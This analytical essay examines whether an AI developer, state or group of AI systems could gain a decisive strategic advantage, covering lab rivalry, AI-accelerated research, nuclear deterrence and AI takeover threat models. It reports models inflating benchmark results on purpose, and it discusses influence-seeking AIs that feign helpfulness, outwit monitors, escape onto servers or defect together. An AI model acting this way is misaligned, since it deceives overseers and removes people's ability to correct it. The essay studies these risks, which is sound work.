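Kokotajlo thought that a company responsible for 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. On these figures, that holds only at the faster pace. If each discovery leaks after a year, a leader with a 30% share can keep at most about 300 of its own discoveries secret at once at the slower pace, but 3,000 at the faster one. Faster progress therefore favours hoarding if spies and leakers don't speed up too. Kokotajlo expected this to make a decisive lead more likely than in past accelerations, but wasn't sure that it would outweigh the fact that leads would be shorter in time.

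A much smaller lead might also be enough. The historical cases suggest at most that 30 years was sufficient, and they don't show that it was necessary. If 500 discoveries were enough, the leader with a 10% share would get there in two years even at the slower pace. One reader of the correction suggested that an overwhelming lead in a single important capability might be as useful as a moderate lead in everything. How much power a given lead would provide is an assumption of the model.

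The argument also looks stronger if the leader is a country. In a reply that Kokotajlo quotes, Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He found this much less plausible for something as small as a company. The model supports this distinction, since a government that controlled several leading developers could pool their secrets and would account for a larger share of all progress than any one of them. Kokotajlo answered that small organisations often gain control of large ones. A company wouldn't have to fight the United States if it could take over the government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism. But it would have to be far better at politics than everyone else trying to influence the same government, many of whom would have their own AI systems.

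Rivals could also unite against the leader. Kokotajlo thought that a coalition to share AI research would be hard to organise, because the research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project, so one project could still end up dominant. With this second reply he concedes most of the point, because a coalition that included most of the world would be very different from one company or one AI ruling it.

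### The case against a single winner

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), argues that several competing AI systems could share power for a long time. Becoming superintelligent first isn't enough to dominate if others are only slightly behind, and rivals that work from the same published science may soon make the same breakthrough. Breakthroughs also take time to turn into power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb didn't explode until July 1945. Meanwhile, a rival only needs to find a way to block domination, which usually takes less time than achieving it.

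This last point is Wu's best, because it means a follower doesn't have to close the whole gap. If the leader is 400 discoveries ahead but a good defence requires only 50 of them, the follower can concentrate on those 50. The nuclear example helps Wu less, because seven years was plenty of time for other countries to build a bomb too, and none did. AI might also shorten the time needed to turn a discovery into a weapon.

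Wu expects diminishing returns to slow the leader and let the others catch up. The formula for the research loop supports this when r is low. With r = 0.5, a three-month lead gives a twofold advantage in software quality at first, but only a 2.5% advantage after ten years. With r = 2, the advantage from the same lead keeps growing. Wu's argument therefore shows that being first helps little unless the loop accelerates or the leader keeps its rivals from learning what it knows, but it doesn't rule out a single winner.

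### How close the leading developers are

In late 2026 the best publicly known models were close together. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. On 27 October it scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50. Three weeks later, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led and GPT-6.2 Astra came second, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, ahead of Opus 5.5.

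New models arrive so often that these rankings partly reflect who released one last. Artificial Analysis published *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 3 September, eleven weeks before its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. At five points in eleven weeks, one point represents about two weeks of progress, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in October was about two weeks. Google's eight-point deficit would have been about four months, yet Google's best score rose ten points in the next three weeks. The conversion from points to time is crude, but a public lead of a few weeks is far less than the 0.3 years (nearly four months) at the bottom of Kokotajlo's range.

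Which model leads also depends on the test. In September, GPT-6 Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index. On the index from the research group Epoch AI, it led by 166 to 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tests in eleven fields, including cybersecurity, biology and AI research, but found it poor at software engineering. A developer could therefore have a decisive advantage in one field while an overall ranking showed a close race.

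Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far the leaders can get ahead of everyone else. The measured lead depends heavily on the test. On 24 October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose developer had promised to release the weights, scored 55 on the old Artificial Analysis index, behind only Opus 5.5. Three days later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version, 60% of which was based on private questions or answers, and the same model scored 46. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader went from 3 points to 12 without either model changing. Artificial Analysis measures this gap in points, but at OpenAI's recent pace, 12 points would be roughly six months and 3 points about six weeks.

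A six-month lead over the makers of open-weight models would be within Kokotajlo's range. But those makers are not the leader's closest rivals, and being ahead of them doesn't help Anthropic or OpenAI against each other.

### What public rankings miss

Public rankings compare only released models, but the most important lead may be in models and methods that companies keep private. A company could use a much better model for its own research for months before selling it. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies go quiet early in the takeoff, so the rankings would look close while the real gap widened.

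Outsiders see little of this hidden work. Between August and October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could use its methods, as one would expect if secret discoveries provided part of its lead. The redactions don't show how large that lead is, because its rivals have the same reason for secrecy.

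How much AI speeds up AI research is the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers. The report argues that AI companies are best placed to track this speedup, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signs would do far worse. But each company has competitive reasons not to share its figures unless the others do too.

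### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Epoch AI tested whether AI could complete a research project on its own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of refining a trained model. Epoch compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

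Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but still failed to match it, so the difficulty was in carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

The test covers a single invention, and the companies have since released better models. It is good evidence that those two models could not run the research loop without people, but much weaker evidence about how much AI helps human researchers. An assistant that can't invent a new method may still write code and run experiments very quickly.

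*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

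Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger boost to researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that capability depends on both software and the computing power used in training. If only software progress speeds up, it has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times faster for capability to improve twice as fast. Software progress depends on both research labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of computers is fixed, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour, because the effect of labour grows only with its square root. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates the required boost at 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 times by now because the easier discoveries have already been made.

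Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, which fits, but such reports are hard to rely on. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project, cites an average of 4 times from an April survey of Anthropic staff, and only 1.04 to 1.2 times from a METR study of coding. METR thought its own study was biased downwards.

Even a reliable figure for Anthropic's speedup wouldn't be enough to determine whether it is pulling ahead of other developers. If OpenAI and Google are speeding up equally, Anthropic's lead in time hasn't changed. METR studied only one company, and the public rankings don't show the others falling behind.

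### Forecasts of an explosion

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, revised its expectations sharply after METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI is making progress 1.7 times faster than its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave under a 4% chance of an effect this large by November 2026. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

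They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent trend with no further acceleration gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. They also use a toy model of takeoff by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep the research loop accelerating. That condition is contested. The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the new forecasts and Cotra's analysis relies on it too. If METR overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, all of these dates are probably too early.

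Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputes the condition that Davidson's result depends on. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil describes this condition as better AI using a fixed pool of computers and data more and more efficiently, through many orders of magnitude, before the gains run out. In the simple formula, Erdil doubts that r stays high enough for long enough when computers and data don't grow. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence for the condition and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A twofold acceleration at one company wouldn't show who is right, because it could be the start of an explosion or a one-time gain from handing over the easier parts of research to AI.

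Even people who expect an intelligence explosion doubt that the first to benefit would keep the advantage. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. But he also warns that China could steal it in the middle of the explosion, and he wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the method for training an AI that replaces researchers, and perhaps the model itself. A thief would still need enough computers to run what it stole, so a leader with far more of them could stay ahead for a while, but a leader without that advantage could lose years of progress over its rivals in a single theft.

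## How a lead in capability becomes the power to win

A lead in AI capability becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if the AI turns better thinking into the means to win conflicts before rivals respond. A developer whose AI is years ahead of everyone else's doesn't yet control an army, a power station or a government. Researchers disagree about how readily the AI could turn such a lead into power.

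### The case that power follows

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up every future military innovation, rather than as just another weapon. Its example is an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Running 10,000 copies would give its owner the equivalent of a million top researchers working around the clock.

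In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale expects the first dangerous technologies to be ones that people already foresee for the next 20 to 50 years, because those are the easiest to reach. H. G. Wells foresaw atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. An AI could also gain power through planning and persuasion, without inventing new hardware.

Small groups have sometimes toppled much larger states with only a modest technological edge. Kokotajlo's *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* gives three examples from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and about two years later he and his allies took the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, got a meeting with the emperor by promising peace, and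 took him hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese troops, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes against enemies with more cannons.

Kokotajlo attributes the invaders' victories to better weapons combined with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had probably learned from earlier conquests. They won even though they knew little about the places they attacked and often fought each other. By analogy, an AI might only need to be somewhat better at strategy than its opponents, and it could work through human followers instead of robots.

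Historians object that the Spaniards didn't win alone. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, stresses the black and native allies who vastly outnumbered the conquistadors. Native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary part. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors in the final assault on the Aztec capital, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. Kokotajlo thinks the alliances support the precedent, because recruiting allies was part of the skill, and the Spaniards later betrayed those allies and ruled the region. Still, the Spaniards came to power after one large native coalition defeated another.

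Disease is a more serious objection. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did and killed the emperor, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico it struck during the fighting. Even if disease had cut both empires' strength by nine-tenths, the Spaniards alone would still have been heavily outnumbered, but an epidemic that kills rulers, officers and farmers can leave a state unable to organise at all. Afonso had no epidemic to help him, though he captured ports and didn't try to conquer whole empires.

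The precedent therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that a small, capable group can defeat a society already divided or in crisis. It is weak evidence about stable states, especially ones with advanced AI of their own. The conquests also took longer than the famous episodes suggest. Spain didn't fully control the Inca lands until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

### Grace's objections

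Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that human power comes from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the oceans. The difference comes from accumulated, shared knowledge and from institutions that help people coordinate. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace infers that an AI somewhat smarter than a person might contribute a lot to one research project but wouldn't outdo a whole society.

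This is convincing about a single AI, but a leading developer would run many copies. Grace accepts that a large group of AI systems might make great progress, and guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. The total amount of thinking that AI systems do matters most, and it depends on how many computers they have and how clever each system is.

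Grace also points out that greater intelligence seems to give people little advantage over other humans. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Grace uses chess to answer the objection that humans are too similar for this to mean much. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't match the world champion until 1997, so the gap between ordinary and excellent human play is wide.

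A better reply is that income measures what one person can sell, and a clever person, unlike an AI, can't make 10,000 copies of themselves. Chess programs also kept improving after they reached the human champion's level. Grace grants that contests usually leave room for improvement, because success depends on being better than the opponent. But opponents can improve too, and Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with verdicts staying much the same.

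Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI might have none of them. Any money it earns probably goes to its owner. These are good reasons to doubt that a moderately superhuman AI could build up power for itself, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a government or company could use AI to build up power, because governments and companies already have these advantages.

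### Experiments, factories and armies

Physical work limits how much an AI gains by thinking faster. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop, half of it spent on thinking and half on experiments and construction. An AI that thought a million times faster would still need five years. In Luuk's simulation, slow physical tests also held back even the cleverest agent.

The usual reply is that much work that seems physical is really mental. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, administration and sales 21% to 22%, and manufacturing and launches the remaining 31% to 51%. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

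Even if research and administration were free, the hardware would be only two to three times cheaper, so a tenfold cut also requires production to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale argues that this is possible because production includes a lot of engineering work, and because many components are expensive mainly for their research and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. The argument about cost is reasonable, but a cheap weapon can still take years to build.

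Armed forces then have to learn to use the weapon. Sam Winter-Levy, a specialist in technology and national security, argues in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*) that states rarely adopt technology as fast as it advances, because they have to test it and update their doctrine and bureaucracy. New software for existing weapons could spread faster. An attacker in a hurry could also skip some tests, but would face a greater chance of failure.

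Slow procurement also hurts defenders. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. The class is supposed to serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up science, an attacker could find weaknesses in such systems faster than their owners could fix them.

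Delays also give secrets more time to leak, though a leak is more likely to save another great power than a small country without the factories to use what it learns.

### Nuclear retaliation as the main test

A state that is far behind in everything else can still deter conquest if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker in return. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have about a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea. Even so, neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on the issues it cares about most.

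The main test of whether an advantage is decisive is therefore whether a rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue others without disrupting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns deterrence. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition, because a rival that can still destroy the leading state's cities can refuse to be ruled.

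*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory has to be before a first strike is worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike eliminates the other side's ability to retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attempt. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If π is 50%, victory has to be worth 102 to justify the strike. If π is 90%, it has to be worth about 12, and if π is 99%, about 2. Retaliation is therefore a strong deterrent until the attacker is nearly certain of success, then weakens quickly.

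*Strategic Preemption* argues that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks) has no deterrent because the winner would dominate everyone else completely. This argument assumes that the winner's AI can defeat existing nuclear weapons, which is disputed.

Near-certainty is very hard to achieve because the attacker has to deal with submarines, mobile launchers and buried silos almost simultaneously, without rehearsing the whole attack. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Killing the other side's leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if an attack has destroyed the country. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk everything on an AI system having located all of China's weapons.

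Strategists disagree about whether a disarming first strike has to be perfect, destroying every enemy nuclear weapon. Most academics hold that even a surviving 10% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who thinks this way would not need a perfect strike, so deterrence would weaken before one became possible.

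Pimpale argues that deterrence has lasted because defeating it costs too much, and that AI could change this. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can easily outbuild the side making interceptors. Pimpale supposes that AI cuts the leader's price to $100,000 per interceptor while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. That is a hundredfold cut, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the two prices equal. Equal prices might be enough for a much richer state, but they wouldn't give it the overwhelming advantage in the example.

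The speed of change may matter as much as the cost. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive partly because threatened states will adapt, but they accept that a very fast intelligence explosion could leave those states too little time to do so. Rivals would notice a huge programme to build missile defences, but they might not notice that a state had started using AI to get much more out of intelligence data it already collected.

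Retaliation also protects a state only from outside attackers. If a company or an AI gained control of a government through persuasion, blackmail or a coup, the new rulers would command the state's missiles.

### The atomic monopoly

During the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, both sides knew the lead would be temporary. Pimpale recounts that several hawks, including senior officers, advocated preventive war in the late 1940s and early 1950s, but the idea never got further than a strategy exercise. Despite the monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and the Western powers responded with an airlift.

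The atomic bombs may not have been enough for world domination anyway. The United States had only about nine in 1946 and about fifty in 1948. Soviet troops might have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack, and the Americans would still have had to occupy the enormous Soviet Union.

The United States also lacked the will to exploit its nuclear monopoly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says that American leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and that they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The monopoly shows that a large lead in a single weapon, even one as powerful as the atomic bomb, doesn't automatically bring domination. It doesn't prove that states with a decisive strategic advantage will decline to use it, because the United States may have lacked the ability to dominate as well as the will.

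Bostrom treats ability and will as separate, but under Pimpale's definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own. A plague that could kill 99% of humanity might therefore give this advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. The definition is useful for predicting what a particular government will do, but political will can change much faster than ability. A new leader or an AI could inherit weapons that the previous government would never have used.

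### Sabotage by rivals

Rival states may act before they know what the leader intends. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state close to a strategic monopoly would provoke sabotage, because its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of its AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. Rivals could start with spying and covert interference and escalate to open attacks on data centres. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual, and rivals could sabotage the project before it was finished.

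Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A threat of sabotage deters only if the state making it is willing to risk war, and with AI it would have to take that risk over a danger that nobody can measure well.

Sabotage is also hard to time. Pimpale argues that it works only if it comes early, because a leader that is far enough ahead has already trained the AI systems it needs. The rival would have to recognise the dangerous moment while the leader kept its best models secret. A rival that acted too soon could start a war over an ordinary AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections and a clear ladder of escalation to reduce these risks. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

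### Whether a leader could promise restraint

The leader could try to prevent sabotage or war by promising not to use its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise credible to other countries. They might doubt it because the gains from domination could far exceed any penalty for breaking it that looks large today, and because the people in charge, or their aims, could change before the country gains the advantage.

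In their model, spending money on reassurance doesn't work by itself, because an aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding war until its AI is ready. It will therefore pay the same costs to appear restrained. A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise can work if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. A damaged reputation is unlikely to be enough, since a dominant state would have less need of others' goodwill.

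A promise can also fail when everyone believes it is sincere. Let c be what the rival would lose in a war now, L what it would lose if the leader later dominated it, and p the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive. The rival does better by waiting only if

p ≤ c / L

If domination would be ten times as bad as war, even an 11% chance of a change of heart is too much for the rival to tolerate. This assumes the leader is certain to get a decisive strategic advantage. If the rival thinks the chance of that is only 50%, it can tolerate up to a 20% chance of a change of heart. Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty realistic, and think moderate reassurance could then be enough to prevent a war.

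Patell and Guest also explore ways to enforce the promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that physically can't fire except in response to an attack. But a rival would find it very hard to verify that the United States had no secret data centre, and an AI that refused to design weapons could still do research that led to them. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today. All these measures bind a government, so they offer little reassurance about an AI the government can't control.

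### How bottlenecks and retaliation change the curve

Once an AI attempting a takeover has to wait for experiments and factories, being much smarter makes it only slightly more likely to win. If robots removed much of that delay, its odds could start to climb quickly with intelligence again.

The threat of nuclear retaliation increases the lead an attacker needs to win, because an attacker able to defeat every conventional army could still fail against a state with a secure second strike. It probably also makes the odds of winning rise more suddenly as the lead grows. If destroying 90% of an arsenal counts as failure and destroying all of it counts as success, the odds barely improve until the attacker is close to being able to destroy the whole arsenal, and then they rise sharply.

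An AI acting on its own would face the same physical bottlenecks as a state, and they might constrain it more. A state already has factories, power stations and people to run them, while an AI would have to keep those people working for it until machines could replace them.

There is little direct evidence on whether nuclear threats would deter an AI. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT played nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. After one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other backed down in only 4 of 28 cases. But the models had nothing real to lose, so the result doesn't show how an AI with something at stake would behave.

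In the first-strike formula, D is the attacker's own loss. A government could lose its cities and most of its people. An AI could lose the data centres, electricity and human workers it depended on, which might deter it just as strongly at first. If it had copies in many countries and machines to maintain them, D could be much smaller. With a 90% chance of a successful strike, victory must be worth 12 to justify attacking when D is 100, but only about 2 when D is 10.

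Retaliation also needs a target, and an AI running in data centres across several countries, including the victim's own, has no homeland to threaten. People could deter it only by being willing to destroy computers and power supplies that they also relied on.

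## Takeovers that need many AI systems

AI systems could take over together even if none of them could do it alone. This could happen suddenly rather than one system at a time. Similarly, thousands of soldiers share an army's weapons, but the army can still depose a government overnight if enough of its units move together. How sudden a takeover is depends on how many AI systems have to turn against people and whether they do so at about the same time.

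### Four kinds of advantage

Carlsmith sorts decisive advantages over humanity by how much AI systems would have to cooperate to use them. With a unilateral advantage, one AI could take over without help from other AIs. With a coordination advantage, a group of AIs could take over by working together, and they have the means to organise it. The other two kinds are correlation advantages, which need no cooperation. People would lose power if every AI in some group sought it in harmful ways during the same period, even if the AIs knew nothing about each other. The period is short for one kind and long for the other.

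| Kind of advantage | What a takeover requires | Carlsmith's view of the chances of preventing the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries | Achievable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Coordination | Every AI in the group tries, and they coordinate | Harder, because the AIs that hold one AI in check could join it |
| Short-term correlation | Every AI in the group seeks power within a short period | Harder still, because keeping AIs from communicating isn't enough |
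| Long-term correlation | Every AI in the group seeks power within a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

From the first row to the third, the advantage gets harder to prevent, but a takeover also needs more AI systems to misbehave. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any AI from ever getting a unilateral advantage. He expects that some group of AIs will probably get a coordination advantage eventually if AI development continues unabated.

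The length of the period matters. Suppose an AI escapes from its developer and copies itself onto servers in one country, and later an unconnected AI does the same in another. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but if they are days apart, people have to handle both at once.

The two kinds of takeover that involve correlation don't fit Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, because the AIs could be rivals and none of them has to end up ruling the world. People could even lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that enough disruption by AI could destroy that ability. This loss would be a catastrophe, but it would count as a takeover only if AI systems controlled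 what happened afterwards.

### When only AI can hold AI in check

People may come to need AI to stop AI hackers, to supervise AI assistants whose work they can't follow, and to fight armies that use AI. Carlsmith concludes from this that if people can stop one powerful AI only with the help of other AIs, all those AIs together may be strong enough to defeat people.

Under Tullock's contest formula with m = 4, an AI twice as strong as humanity has a 94% chance of winning, but 16% if an equally strong second AI defends people. If the second AI joins the attack, the two have a 99.6% chance of winning together. Most of the rise from 16% to 99.6% comes from the second AI no longer defending people. People can therefore lose even if the second AI doesn't plot with the attacker or want power.

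The same example shows why drawing a separate takeover-odds curve for each AI can mislead. Each AI's odds look low as long as the other defends people, but the odds for the two together are close to 1.

Carlsmith's conclusion is convincing as a claim about strength, but a coordination advantage also requires AIs that can coordinate. They may be unable to communicate without people noticing, may want different things, or may not trust each other to share power afterwards. The premise could also be false, because people might hold a powerful AI in check with software that pursues no goals of its own, or with defences that need far fewer resources than the attacks they stop. Carlsmith thinks the premise will probably come true if development continues, and that keeping AIs from coordinating could be an important defence while they are only somewhat more capable than people.

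A group of AIs with this much power might not need to attack anyone. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared handing work over to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. Once these workers did almost everything, nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose people who wanted to reverse the change.

Most armies already have something like a coordination advantage within their own country, because they could overthrow the government if every soldier joined in. They rarely do, partly because most soldiers don't want to and partly because a conspiracy that large is hard to organise. Organising might be much easier for copies of one AI model, so people would have to rely more on the AIs not wanting to take over.

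### What correlation does to the odds

Suppose ten AIs do important work, each has a 10% chance of defecting (turning against the people it works for), and a takeover succeeds only if all ten defect. If their decisions are independent, the chance of a takeover is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the ten are copies of one model and always make the same decision, the chance is 10%.

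Real systems would probably fall somewhere in between. The last column of the table assumes a 1% chance that all ten AIs share a flaw that makes them defect together. Otherwise they decide independently. Each AI's overall chance of defecting is still 10%.

| Defections needed for a takeover | Independent AIs | Copies that decide alike | 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.00000001% | 10% | 1% |
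| At least five | 0.16% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Any one | 65% | 10% | 62% |

When all ten have to defect, the shared flaw accounts for almost all of the risk. Adding ninety more AIs with the same flaw would leave the risk at 1%. The safety of such an arrangement therefore depends more on what the AIs have in common than on how many there are. Dung and Mai make a similar point about safety techniques, which can back each other up only to the extent that they don't all fail under the same conditions.

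If any one of the ten AIs could take over by itself, however, independent AIs are much more dangerous than identical ones, because each is a separate chance of disaster. Variety among AI systems protects people against takeovers that need many AIs, but makes it more likely that at least one AI will try to take over alone.

There are good reasons to expect AI systems' choices to be strongly correlated. A company serves its customers with many copies of a few models, and in late 2026 the three highest-ranked developers were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies train their models in similar ways, so even models from different companies are not fully independent. But copies of a model can receive different instructions and information, so they won't always make the same choice.

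### Correlated automation failure

Many AIs could also defect together because of an event that affects them all. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes two ways of losing control, and doubts that either will resemble the familiar picture of one malicious AI surprising its creators. In the first, humans slowly lose influence. The second, which Christiano calls "going out with a bang", begins slowly but ends in a sudden breakdown.

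The scenario starts with training, which tries out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence has a reason to score well, because developers give more responsibility to systems that do. Training could therefore produce influence-seeking systems without anyone intending it. Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and far fewer match what its developers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything from seeking influence.

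Influence-seeking AI systems would be hard to remove. If developers reward AIs that seem helpful and honest, seeming helpful and honest becomes the best way to gain influence. To suppress an influence-seeking system, a monitor has to understand it better than it understands the monitor. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the monitors have to be AI systems, and training may make them influence-seeking too.

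At first, influence-seeking AI systems make themselves useful, with occasional failures such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. If people are good at stopping these failures while they are small, they might never see a medium-sized one that would convince them to adopt a real solution. Meanwhile, people depend more and more on automation, until they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking AI then has more to gain from its position after a catastrophe than from continuing to behave well.

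Christiano expected the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems fail in response to the shock. Their failures make it worse and push other systems into conditions they didn't encounter in training. Those systems fail too, and frightened people add to the confusion. Some AIs might defect deliberately while others malfunction. Unlike an ordinary accident, the catastrophe would leave behind influence-seeking systems that people probably couldn't get rid of. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

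In Carlsmith's terms this is a short-term correlation advantage, since the AIs never have to communicate. A shock makes defection more attractive to all of them at once, and each defection can encourage the next. Suppose ten AIs each wait until a certain number of others have defected, and that number is 0 for the first AI, 1 for the second, and so on up to 9 for the tenth. The first defects, which triggers the second, and the chain continues until all ten have defected. If the second AI is slightly more cautious and waits for two others instead of one, only the first defects.

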